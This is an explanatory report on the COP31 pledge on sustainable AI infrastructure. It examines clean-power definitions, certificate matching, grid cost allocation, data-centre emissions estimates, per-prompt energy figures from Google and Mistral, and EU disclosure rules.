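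The number of endorsements gives every signatory the same weight, whether it is South Korea or a small think tank that subscribes to an AI service. If Amazon signed, the count would rise only from 90 to 91, even though the signatories would then control far more electricity.

The number of signatories could also grow quickly without the pledge covering much more electricity. EAUC, a sustainability network for universities and colleges, is calling on institutions across higher and vocational education to endorse it. If a hundred universities signed, the total would more than double from 90, but few universities run data centres on the scale of a cloud company. Their signatures could still be useful, because universities buy AI services, train engineers and research ways of measuring AI's footprint.

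A better measure would be the signatories' share of the world's data-centre capacity or electricity use. There is no published figure for this share, and calculating it would require the full list of signatories and a rule against double counting. Otherwise, a data centre in South Korea that belonged to a signatory company would be counted under both the government and the company.

The governments of the United States and China have not signed. Counting governments alone, this means that roughly 70% or more of global data-centre electricity use, on the IEA's 2024 shares, is in countries outside the pledge. The true figure is probably much higher, since most other large economies also seem to be missing. Eight small countries could still have more than a negligible share, since some small countries, such as Ireland and Singapore, host far more data centres than their size would suggest.

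Alibaba's signature extends the pledge to data centres in China, even though the Chinese government has not signed. Alibaba runs one of the country's largest cloud businesses and develops the Qwen family of AI models, so it may well use more electricity than most of the other endorsers combined. It is unclear which annex commitments it selected, if any.

Even a perfect measure of coverage would show only who had signed, not what they had changed. Alibaba might have planned all its purchases of clean power before October 2026, and Amazon might cut more emissions outside the pledge than every signatory does within it. Measuring the pledge's effect would require comparing what signatories did after signing with what they had already planned.

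## Clean power for data centres, and who pays for the grid

The first of the pledge's four actions, to power and build AI infrastructure sustainably, covers both the source of a data centre's electricity and the grid that delivers it. The COP31 Presidency gives two examples that concern the grid: connecting data centres so that the extra demand "can be met sustainably", and "appropriately allocating" the costs of infrastructure, including transmission upgrades. Two companies could follow this wording and still have very different emissions, depending on which power they count as clean, how they count it and how fast they grow.

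### What counts as zero- and low-emission energy

The pledge does not define "zero- and low-emission energy", but the phrase is probably meant to cover technologies similar to those governments listed at COP28 in 2023. In decision 1/CMA.5, they called for faster progress on "zero- and low-emission technologies" and gave renewables, nuclear power, carbon capture and low-carbon hydrogen as examples. The pledge's preamble cites that decision, but for a different passage.

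In June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked AI companies to commit to powering their data centres with renewable energy by 2030, according to The National's *UN chief launches AI green charter to curb data centres* (2026). His request is narrower than the pledge because it leaves out nuclear power and carbon capture, and unlike the pledge, it sets a deadline.

The table applies both readings to four kinds of supply. The emissions figures are median life-cycle estimates, which include mining, construction and fuel supply. They come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2014 assessment and are in grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour.

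| Supply | Emissions (g/kWh) | Zero- or low-emission, as at COP28? | Renewable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farm | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear plant | 12 | Yes | No |
| Gas plant with carbon capture | 170 | Probably | No |
| Gas plant plus purchased certificates | 490 at the plant | No, unless certificates count | No, unless certificates count |

Solar and nuclear power clearly fit the pledge's wording because neither emits CO2 while running. A government that opposes nuclear power for other reasons would struggle to argue that nuclear plants emit too much.

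Gas with carbon capture is harder to classify. The equipment removes most of the CO2 from the exhaust, but some escapes, and methane leaks from wells and pipelines. The pledge doesn't define how much of these remaining emissions would count as "low". The EU's rules on sustainable investment set a general limit for electricity from gas of 100 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour over the life cycle, which the median plant in the table would exceed. A plant with very good capture and little methane leakage could meet it.

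The fourth case depends on accounting. A renewable energy certificate shows that a generator somewhere produced one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, and the generator can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. Suppose a data centre runs on a gas plant and its owner buys a certificate for every megawatt-hour it uses. The plant still burns as much gas as before. Emissions elsewhere fall only if the purchase leads someone to generate more renewable power, which is unlikely if the certificates come from a wind farm that was already running profitably.

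Under the most widely used corporate accounting rules, the answer also depends on who owns the gas plant. If the data-centre company owns it, the emissions count as the company's direct emissions, and certificates do not cancel them. If the company buys power from a grid full of gas plants, it can use certificates to report that electricity as zero-emission. The pledge's phrase "powered by" suggests physical supply, but a company that already reports this way could easily read it as allowing certificates.

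The distinction matters because developers are planning to power many data centres with gas. Hundreds of large AI data centres under construction in the United States could cause hundreds of millions of tons of emissions in the coming years, according to *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers* (Feldscher, 2026).

### Why a rising share is not a falling total

The pledge's example for clean power is running a larger share of "AI and data-centre infrastructure" on clean energy. Ata (2026) notes in *COP31 Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü* that participants set any numbers themselves. But even a company that sets an ambitious share can use more fossil power if its total electricity use grows.

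A hypothetical company uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year, half of it clean. Some years later it uses 200 GWh, 70% of it clean. The clean share has risen by 20 percentage points, but the company's use of electricity that isn't clean has also risen by 20%, from 50 GWh to 60 GWh.

If a company uses *E* units of electricity and a share *s* is clean, it draws *E* × (1 − *s*) units from other sources. When *E* doubles, the unclean share has to halve to keep that amount constant. The company in the example would therefore have needed 75% clean power rather than 70%. At 70%, it uses more unclean electricity than before if its total use grows by more than about 67%.

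Such growth is plausible. The biggest technology companies used 240% more electricity in 2025 than in 2022, according to a report by the advocacy group Climate Action Against Disinformation that the Associated Press cited in WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026). A company that started with 50% clean power and increased its consumption that much would have needed about 85% clean power by 2025 to avoid using more power from other sources.

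The wording is also odd because it refers to a share of infrastructure rather than electricity. A company with a 10-megawatt site on clean power and a 100-megawatt site on gas could say that half of its data centres run on clean energy. If both ran at the same rate, the clean site would account for only about 9% of the electricity. A signatory that wanted credible figures would report clean and total electricity in gigawatt-hours, along with the share.

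### Matching by the year and by the hour

A company also has to choose the period over which it compares its clean purchases with its consumption. Most companies that advertise "100% renewable" power use a year. They count their consumption as matched if they buy one certificate for each megawatt-hour they use that year, regardless of the hour or season when the generators ran.

In an illustrative case, a data centre draws a constant 100 megawatts (MW) for all 8,760 hours of a year, which comes to 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The operator buys 876 GWh of certificates from a solar farm on the same grid and reports that all of its electricity is renewable.

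But the data centre also runs at night. Suppose the farm's output, hour by hour, covers 35% of the data centre's use, or about 307 GWh. The other 569 GWh comes from the rest of the grid, at night and in dull weather. If the grid emits 0.4 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, generating this electricity emits about 228,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, none of which the operator reports under yearly matching.

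Yearly matching has a reasonable defence. To produce 876 GWh in a fairly sunny place, the solar farm would need a capacity of about 400 MW, so at midday it might produce four times what the data centre uses. The surplus goes to other customers, and over the year it also comes to 569 GWh. If it displaced equally dirty power, at 0.4 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, it would save as much CO2 as the data centre caused at night.

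The defence weakens as a grid gains solar power, because the midday surplus then displaces output from other solar farms as well as gas plants. The surplus might then save only 0.1 kilograms of emissions per kilowatt-hour, or 57,000 tonnes a year, a quarter of what the night-time supply emits. It saves nothing if the operator has bought certificates from a farm that would have produced the same electricity anyway.

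The two methods can give very different results for the same company. Google has matched its yearly electricity use with renewable purchases since 2017, but it reported that carbon-free sources covered only about 66% of its use hour by hour in 2024. A company can raise its hourly figure by adding wind power, batteries, geothermal or nuclear plants to its solar contracts, or by shifting some computing to sunnier hours. These measures usually cost more than buying certificates.

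The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private standard-setter whose emissions accounting rules most large companies use, is revising its "scope 2" standard, which covers indirect emissions from purchased energy. In a draft released for consultation in October 2025, it proposed that companies match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour and buy them from generators that could plausibly supply their grid.

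Large technology companies disagree about hourly matching. Google has supported it, while Amazon and Meta have favoured rules that credit companies for the emissions their purchases avoid, wherever the generator is. The Protocol published a summary of the responses in July 2026, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026). The Protocol planned a second consultation later in the year and expected to publish the new standard in 2027. Until then, the existing standard allows yearly matching.

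The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, has acted sooner but asks for less. It will require major energy users to disclose how closely renewable generation matches their use hour by hour, according to Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*. A company could disclose a poor match and still comply, but customers and investors could see the gap. Wright expects that some of Britain's largest businesses may have to review their tariffs.

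The new scope 2 standard could therefore appear before the pledge's first stocktake at the end of 2027. If signatories report clean-power shares there without stating their method, nobody will be able to compare the figures. A 70% share counted by the hour might well be a cleaner supply than a 90% share counted by the year.

### Türkiye's 60% target

Türkiye's own action plan, which President Erdoğan announced in June 2026, includes goals for 2030 of at least 1 gigawatt (GW) of data centres and at least 60% low-carbon electricity under long-term contracts. These goals are a useful test because they are numerical. The government hopes to attract at least $10 billion of investment for the plan, mostly private, according to Anadolu Ajansı.

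Data centres rarely run at full capacity, so the table gives two cases. The 58% rate is the central assumption in a study of American data centres, discussed below. Both columns assume exactly 1 GW, exactly 60% low-carbon power and 0.4 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour for the other 40%.

| | Running at 100% | Running at 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in a year | 8.8 TWh | 5.1 TWh |
| From low-carbon sources | 5.3 TWh | 3.0 TWh |
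| From other sources | 3.5 TWh | 2.0 TWh |
| CO2 from other sources | 1.4 million tonnes | 0.8 million tonnes |

The 60% target sets a minimum share but doesn't cap emissions. If Türkiye built 2 GW and met the target exactly, every figure in the table would double.

It is unclear whether the government means 60% over the year or in each hour. If operators met the 60% entirely with solar contracts counted by the year, solar could supply no more than 35% of their electricity in the hours they used it, on the assumption in the earlier example. At full capacity they would then draw at least 5.7 TWh a year from other sources, rather than the 3.5 TWh left if the 60% were met in every hour. A mixture of solar, wind, hydropower and geothermal energy, all of which Türkiye has, would cover much more of their use hour by hour. The minister's speech doesn't define "low-carbon" either, so power from Akkuyu,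 the country's first nuclear plant, could presumably count.

Renewables already generate somewhat under half of Türkiye's electricity, so a data centre with no special contract would get a similar share by connecting to the grid. The 60% target is a modest improvement on that.

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular generator or supplier. How much clean power it adds depends on which generator signs it. It gives the developer of a new wind or solar farm a predictable income that banks will lend against. This is the main advantage over certificates, which often sell for too little to determine whether anyone builds a plant. If a data centre signs with an existing dam, however, it only takes over clean power that other customers were using, and the country may burn more coal or gas to replace it.

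### The comparison with Denmark

The comparison between American hyperscale data centres and Denmark comes from a study of 403 sites, published in *Nature Sustainability* on the day the pledge launched. Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici of Harvard, who led the study, estimated that these sites caused about 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 emissions between May 2024 and April 2025.

No public list of such facilities exists, so the team compiled its own and checked every site against satellite images, as Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, explains. The researchers deliberately did not rely on companies' sustainability reports. They then worked in two further steps, according to Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a preprint of the study:

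1. They multiplied each site's electrical capacity by an assumed rate of use. They could not observe the real rates, so they tried several between 48% and 70%, with 58% as the central case.
2. They assigned each site to the grid region that supplies it and divided its demand among the region's power plants in proportion to their yearly output. If a coal plant generated 10% of a region's electricity, they assumed that it supplied 10% of the data centre's. Official data on each plant then gave the emissions.

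The central estimate for electricity was 82 TWh, about 1.8% of American consumption, with a range of 68 to 99 TWh. Estimated emissions ranged from 21 to 31 million tonnes. Gas supplied about 38% of the electricity and coal about 15%.

Denmark emitted 25.57 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, according to World Bank data cited in EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026). This excludes methane and other greenhouse gases, of which Denmark's farms produce a good deal. The comparison with US data centres is fair for CO2, but the two figures differ by far less than the study's own uncertainty, so "about as much as Denmark" is safer than "more than Denmark". The headline of Kobie (2026), *US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark*, is even less precise. The sites use more *electricity* than Denmark, but the country uses more energy in total because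 its cars, boilers and factories also burn fuel.

The previous peer-reviewed estimate was 10.5 million tonnes for 2018, when hyperscale sites used about 23 TWh. The two studies used different methods, so comparing them requires caution. Taken at face value, their figures imply that electricity use rose 3.6-fold and emissions about 2.4-fold. As with the invented company above, total emissions rose even though emissions per kilowatt-hour fell, in this case by nearly a third, from about 460 grams to 314.

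The study covers an estimated 56% to 82% of the electricity that American hyperscale data centres use, and the researchers could not separate AI from other computing. The emissions estimate is also sensitive to the power plant data used; the June preprint gave a considerably higher total for the same amount of electricity. Even so, outside experts told the Associated Press that the modelling was reasonable, given how little companies publish.

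The team used the average electricity mix in each region, so a company that paid for a new wind farm gets no special credit for it. The wind farm only makes the regional mix slightly cleaner for everyone. If the company counted its own power contracts instead, it could report much lower emissions for the same building, and both figures could be correct, each under its own rules.

Dominici writes that generating a unit of electricity emitted more than twice as much carbon in Wyoming as in Oregon. Virginia had 142 of the 403 sites, and these used about a quarter of the electricity consumed by all the sites. This concentration puts the cost of new power lines on a few regional grids.

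### How a grid upgrade reaches household bills

At the launch of the pledge, Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, said, "We cannot ask people to accept higher bills", according to WGAU. Data centres can affect other people's bills because of the way many countries pay for their grids.

A large data centre may need a new substation, a line to its site and stronger transmission lines further away. The utility builds these and recovers the money through its customers' rates over several decades, usually with a return for its investors. A regulator decides how to divide the cost among households, shops and industry, often by each group's share of peak demand.

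In another invented example, a local grid costs $80 million a year and serves customers with a combined peak demand of 800 MW. A data centre with a peak of 200 MW joins them. It now accounts for 20% of the peak, so it pays 20% of all grid costs, old and new. The other customers' payments then depend on the yearly cost of the upgrade.

| Yearly cost of the upgrade | Total grid cost | Data centre pays | Everyone else pays | Change for everyone else |
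|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $90 million | $18 million | $72 million | −$8 million |
| $20 million | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million | None |
| $40 million | $120 million | $24 million | $96 million | +$16 million |
| $40 million, but the data centre closes | $120 million | Nothing | $120 million | +$40 million |

In the third row, if 500,000 households pay half of the increase, each pays an extra $16 a year. In the first row, their bills fall because the data centre helps pay for the existing grid. New demand raises other customers' bills when the upgrade costs more per megawatt than the old grid did, or when the data centre never uses the capacity the utility built for it.

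Regulators worry most about the last row. A utility may expect a power line to last 40 years, while an AI company's plans can change within two years. Developers also request connections for the same project in several places and then build in only one of them.

A company that pays for all the grid upgrades its data centres need can still contribute to higher bills, because electricity becomes more expensive for everyone on the grid if demand grows faster than supply. In PJM, the regional market that includes Virginia and much of Ohio, the independent monitor has attributed billions of dollars in extra costs to data-centre demand.

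### Special tariffs, and what companies say

To protect other customers, some regulators have approved special tariffs, with separate prices and conditions for very large users. Ohio's regulator approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centres larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. They must also show that they can afford this and pay a fee if they leave early. A data centre that reserved 200 MW would pay for at least 170 MW, which discourages owners from exaggerating their needs. After the tariff took effect, data-centre requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many had been speculative.

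In June 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which applies mainly to new electricity users of 75 MW or more. It directs the state's regulator to make these users contribute to the cost of connecting to the grid. They must also pay at least $100,000 for the initial study of their request and disclose whether they are seeking a connection elsewhere in the state.

The Ohio tariff guarantees the utility a minimum payment, while the Texas law more directly addresses connection costs. Other customers could still have to pay something under either one. In Ohio, for example, a line could outlast the 12-year commitment by decades.

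WRI goes further and favours "requiring companies to pay for their own grid upgrades". Under that rule, the data centre in the third row of the table would pay the full $40 million instead of $24 million, and other customers would pay no more than before. If the data centre also paid 20% of the cost of the old grid, the other customers' total would fall to $64 million.

The pledge's phrase "appropriately allocating" costs is compatible with all of these outcomes. A government could decide that the company should pay for everything, or that the $24 million is appropriate because the region wants the jobs. The pledge includes no principle for choosing between them, such as a rule that whoever causes a cost should pay it.

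WRI's rule would be a firmer starting point than "appropriately", but the looser wording has some merit. The owner of an upgrade is easy to identify when a line runs to a single building. But a stronger transmission line 100 kilometres away may also serve a new factory, carry wind power and prevent blackouts in a city. If the data centre had to pay for all of it, the other users would get a better grid at its expense. Someone has to allocate the cost of shared lines, and WRI's rule would need to define a company's "own" upgrade.

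The companies mostly accept that they should cover their costs. In January 2026, Microsoft announced that it would ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough that its data centres did not raise other customers' bills. In March, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and several others signed a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to pay for the new generation and grid upgrades their data centres need. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta all stayed away from the Antalya pledge eight months later, but probably not because they were reluctant to promise money for the grid.

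They object to how regulators go about it. In the Ohio case, the industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, argued that the tariff discriminated against data centres because a steelworks with the same demand would not face the same terms. That seems a fair point about the 85% minimum, since the risk to other customers comes from the size of the connection and the chance that the user leaves. But a regulator might reply that data centres were making most of the speculative requests.

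Companies also point out that large users can lower bills, as in the first row of the table, and there is some evidence for this. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that American states where electricity demand had grown fastest in the previous five years tended to see smaller price rises. But much of that growth used spare capacity on existing grids. Where data centres have used up that capacity, as in parts of Virginia, a new one is more likely to have the effect shown in the third row.

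## Measuring and disclosing what AI uses

A regulator needs to know how much power each data centre draws to divide the cost of a power line fairly, and a buyer can pick an efficient AI service only if rival sellers include the same things in their figures. The pledge's second action, on responsible design and purchasing, and its third, on assessment and reporting, both depend on such information.

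The COP31 Presidency cites three documents in a footnote to the second action. One is a 2022 ITU supplement on efficiency criteria for AI and other new technologies. Another is a 2024 report on resource-efficient generative AI by UNESCO and University College London. The third, ITU-T L.1801, is the most important because it sets out a complete method for measuring the footprint of an AI system. ITU expects its standards to help implement the pledge.

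### How L.1801 works

ITU's *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), numbered L.1801, dates from February 2026. It sets out a form of life-cycle assessment, which covers environmental impact from raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. ITU wrote it jointly with ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications. The final draft of ETSI's version, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), has the same technical content.

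ITU's standards, which it calls "Recommendations", are voluntary. L.1801 contains requirements, but they apply only to an assessor who wants to claim compliance. The eight supporters that ITU lists are mostly telecoms and network companies, including Nokia, Orange and ZTE, and none is a large AI developer.

An assessor first decides what the AI system is. It may be a whole product, such as a chatbot, part of a digital service, such as a video-conferencing tool, or part of another kind of product. ETSI gives the example of a smart fridge with a basic mode that doesn't use AI and an enhanced mode that uses AI to adjust the cooling to the food inside. The assessor has to include the AI when studying the enhanced mode, but should leave it out when studying only the basic mode.

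The second choice is the unit of service, or "functional unit", such as "per kilometre" in a comparison of cars. For text generation, ETSI suggests a given number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) in the prompt, the answer and any "thinking" the model does before answering. The unit should also specify quality, but ETSI concedes that this is hard to define for text. A small model that needs three attempts at a question could therefore look better per token than a large one that answers correctly the first time.

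Next, the assessor sorts the work on the system into four stages:

- **Raw materials** covers mining and processing for the hardware.
- **Production** covers making the hardware, and also designing, testing and initially training the model.
- **Use** covers running the model for users, cooling the machines, and any later retraining.
- **End of life** covers disposing of the hardware and retiring the system.

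Assessors have to report training separately. They can measure the initial training but can usually only estimate how much retraining will follow.

Most AI systems share their hardware with other software, so the assessor has to divide the hardware's impact among them. ETSI suggests dividing it in proportion to the energy or time each one uses. The two methods can give different results, since a service that occupies a server for 30% of the time but runs it at an especially high load might use 40% of its electricity.

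The impact of training is harder to divide, because many products may use the same foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to different tasks. ETSI spreads this impact over the estimated volume of use and the number of models derived from the original. If training a model caused 20,000 tonnes of CO2 emissions and the assessor expects a billion answers over the model's lifetime, each answer's share is 20 grams. With 20 billion answers the share falls to 1 gram, and with 100 billion to 0.2 grams. An optimistic sales forecast can therefore make each answer look cleaner, and ETSI advises caution here because AI use is growing so fast.

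The assessor then collects data, mainly on measured electricity use, the types of servers and chips, the extra electricity for cooling, and the volumes of data stored and transmitted. For emissions from electricity, ETSI prefers "market-based" figures, which credit a company for the clean power it has bought under contract or through certificates. "Location-based" figures, which use the average emissions of the local grid, are the second choice.

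This method leaves assessors a lot of freedom. Climate change is the only impact they must cover, so a report can leave out water, land and metals, although ETSI recommends a broader approach. The assessment can stop before the use stage and omit processes that would barely change the result. An assessor can also claim partial compliance, with an explanation. Two companies could therefore both follow L.1801 and publish figures that differ several-fold for reasons unrelated to efficiency. But they would have to state their choices and test how much those choices affect the results, so a specialist could work out why the figures differ.

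L.1801 also applies only to individual systems. A government that selects item A2 of the pledge, the national inventory, can't use L.1801 to calculate a total for all AI in the country. ITU is working on a separate text for that purpose, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, which will cover cities, countries and the world.

There is little practical experience with the method so far. In *Measuring the environmental footprint of ICTs*, an ITU presentation from May, Úbeda (2026) appealed for early users to test L.1801 and help build a first set of evidence. Úbeda also criticized current approaches for relying on estimates instead of measurements.

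### Google's two figures for one prompt

Six months before L.1801 appeared, Google published measurements of the electricity used by Gemini, its AI assistant. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a typical text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), or 0.10 Wh when they counted only the AI chips, as many earlier studies had done.

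The researchers recorded the power that the machines running Gemini, and the smaller models that sort and route prompts, drew from their power supplies. They multiplied the power by the running time, added the data centre's overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts over at least a day. They calculated the overhead using power usage effectiveness, the standard ratio of a site's total electricity use to the electricity that reaches its computers. Google's average is 1.09, so cooling and other losses add about 9%.

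| What the figure covers (May 2025) | Wh per prompt | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 | – |
| AI chips, average of all data centres | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The larger figure is 2.4 times the smaller one, but the wider boundary explains only part of the difference. The 0.10 Wh figure also leaves out 90% of the data centres, to imitate a laboratory test on machines that are always busy. With all the data centres included, the chips alone use 0.14 Wh, so the wider boundary multiplies the figure by about 1.7. Google Cloud described the narrower calculation as "an optimistic scenario at best".

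Other published figures vary even more. Results from two test methods for the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, differed about sixfold, at roughly 0.3 and 1.7 Wh per prompt. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 Wh but did not explain what the figure covered, so Elsworth and colleagues could not compare it with their own.

The 0.24 Wh is a median, which makes it a poor guide to total consumption. The team calculated the average energy per prompt for each of Google's models, ranked the models by that figure, and took the value for the one that handled the middle prompt. If 90 prompts use 0.2 Wh each and ten very long ones use 5 Wh each, the median is 0.2 Wh but the mean is 0.68 Wh. Multiplying the median by 100 would miss about 70% of the electricity. The researchers chose the median because a few heavy prompts distort the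 mean, and that choice is reasonable for describing an ordinary request.

The paper leaves out training, users' own devices and the networks that carry the data. The researchers considered the network inside the data centre negligible for text. The Decoder, a technology news site, accepted that this might be true for simple prompts but noted that longer requests, images and video put far more strain on the connections between chips. It added that training still makes up a large part of AI's energy use.

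Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, whose estimates Google had cited, called Google's comparison with earlier research misleading. According to Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt*, Google had compared its on-site water use with his highest figure for total use and ignored the water that power stations consume. Neowin's *Experts accuse Google of downplaying AI water use* reported that Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, another researcher on AI's footprint, also objected to the market-based carbon figure.

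Ren also told The Verge that Google was "hiding the critical information". Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, objected that this made it sound as if Google was deliberately withholding something. The objection is fair for the carbon figure, because the researchers state which method they used and give the 2024 emissions per kilowatt-hour under both (94 grams market-based and 345 grams location-based). At 0.24 Wh, the electricity accounts for 0.083 grams of CO2 equivalent under the location-based method, compared with 0.023 grams under the market-based method Google used. Adding 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware, brings the totals to about 0.09 and 0.03 grams. The critics are right that Google's choice of method lowers the result, by a factor of almost three, but readers can calculate the higher figure from the published numbers. Google gave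 no figure for training, so a similar calculation isn't possible there.

The measurement is also dated. Google reported that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, and the models and how people use them have changed a great deal since then.

### Mistral's wider count

In July 2025, a month before Google's paper, the French company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2. Carbone 4, a climate consultancy, did the assessment with support from France's environment agency, ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives separate results for the model as a whole and for a single answer.

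By January 2025, Mistral's model had caused 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions, consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water and used up scarce materials equivalent to 660 kilograms of antimony, the metal specialists use as a common reference. Mistral labels this as the footprint of training but also writes "after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear how much of the total comes from running the model. Each additional answer of 400 tokens, about a page of text, caused 1.14 grams of emissions. This figure includes making and powering the servers, but not users' devices. Mistral gave no figure in watt-hours.

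Mistral's 1.14 grams is about 35 times Google's 0.03 for Gemini, but the two companies count emissions differently. Mistral used location-based emissions, and recalculating Google's figure on the same basis shrinks the gap to about 12 times. The rest could come from differences in model size, answer length, local grids or how fully each company uses its machines. Mistral found that a model ten times larger causes about ten times the impact for the same number of tokens, and Google's median prompt may well have gone to a fairly small model.

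Mistral also wants future audits to use location-based emissions, while L.1801 gives preference to market-based ones. Companies can avoid this conflict by publishing both figures, as Google effectively did.

This is useful in purchasing, which the pledge's second action and item B2 both mention. A ministry buying a chatbot could ask every bidder for the electricity use and emissions of the same task, such as a 400-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt, with the same boundary and both kinds of emissions figure. It could also test whether a smaller model does the job well enough. Mistral AI suggests that public bodies include model size and efficiency in their purchasing criteria. The advice seems sound, though it would also suit Mistral's business because the company makes comparatively small models.

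### Hardware, reuse and waste

Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* reports that making the chips, servers and buildings accounted for a significant share of the total footprint, although electricity was the main source of emissions. The consultants could only approximate the hardware's share because chip makers such as Nvidia had not released enough data. Mistral called its whole study a first approximation, partly for this reason.

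The world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, according to Úbeda, or nearly 8 kilograms per person. The total covers all electronics, and AI hardware is probably a small part of it. But AI companies replace their equipment quickly, so the hardware they are installing now will become waste within a few years.

An operator can reuse hardware by moving a chip that is too slow for training to simpler work, selling the server to a less demanding user, or removing working parts for repairs. Recycling recovers only some of the metals and loses all the energy that went into making the chip, so it generally makes sense as the last step. Data security makes reuse harder, because an operator has to wipe every drive thoroughly before selling it, and many companies prefer to shred them.

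Longer use isn't always better for the climate, however. Consider an old server that uses 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year and a new one that does the same work with half as much. Making the new one causes 2 tonnes of CO2 emissions. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the new server saves 1 tonne a year and makes up for its manufacture in two years. On a very clean grid, at 0.05 kilograms, it saves only 125 kilograms a year and would need 16 years. As data centres switch to clean power, the case for keeping old hardware therefore becomes stronger. (This example ignores toxic waste and mining, which favour longer use on any grid.)

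To show progress on this part of the second action, a signatory could report the weight of the servers and chips it had reused, recycled and thrown away. ETSI lists this among its examples of useful data.

### Measuring, reporting and publishing

A company can measure its electricity use and tell no one, report the result to an authority that keeps it confidential, or publish it. The pledge's third action mentions "assessment and reporting" but not who should receive the reports. In item A1, governments request that AI providers "disclose" data, which could also mean either to the public or only to the government.

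The EU has two sets of binding rules, and they are much clearer on this. The first covers data centres. According to the European Commission, the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of sites with a power demand above 500 kilowatts to report on their performance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. Operators submitted their first reports in September 2024 and have had to report by 15 May each year since. The reports cover electricity and water use, waste heat and renewable energy, among other things.

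The public sees much less. Member states are supposed to make operators publish information about each site, but the directive exempts information legally protected as a business secret. The European Commission says the EU's own database contains the information "in an aggregated form". The Commission's public dashboards show the combined figures, but not those for individual sites.

This should change somewhat in 2027. On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), under which individual sites would receive a sustainability label. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council had two months to object and that the first labels should appear in 2027. The scheme uses data that operators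 already report, but the label showed only part of that data in the version that DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* examined.

The second set of rules is the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to document each model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the figure can base an estimate on the computing resources it used. This is less strict than The Decoder suggests when it says providers have to document their energy use "in detail". Providers give the documentation to the EU's AI Office when it asks, and do not have to publish it. Most open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk".

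| | Who acts | What they must do | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge, third action | Every signatory | Support assessment and reporting (voluntary) | Whatever signatories choose to publish |
| EU data-centre reporting | Operators of sites above 500 kW | Report energy, water and other data every year | Combined figures, and whatever operators publish |
| EU rating scheme | Operators of sites above 500 kW | Display a label, probably from 2027 | Selected results for each site |
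| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Document energy use and supply it on request | No energy figures |

Neither the data-centre rules, which apply to buildings, nor the AI Act, which applies to models, gives the public the electricity use of a particular AI service. One building may run AI alongside email and online shops, and one model may run in dozens of buildings. But the rules do apply to American companies that operate data centres or sell models in Europe. On paper, Microsoft and Google, which did not join the pledge, have firmer obligations there than any signatory has under it.

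### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory disclosure is that voluntary figures are selective. A company decides what to count and when to publish, and one that counts broadly risks looking worse than a rival that counts only what its chips use. A common rule would remove that disadvantage. It would also help researchers. The comparison with Denmark, for example, relied on an assumption about how heavily American data centres used their capacity. Not all companies oppose compulsory disclosure. Mistral AI suggests that reporting the impacts of training a model and of each use "could be mandatory".

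Many operators object that their energy data is commercially sensitive, and DLA Piper, a law firm, reports that confidentiality has already caused several difficulties under the EU rules. The concern is partly justified, because a rival could estimate a site's spare capacity from its monthly electricity use, or its costs from the energy used per prompt. But a yearly total for a site reveals far less, and Google chose to publish its energy per prompt. Regulators could also delay publication by a year. Publishing only national totals would protect secrets better, but would prevent anyone from comparing individual data centres.

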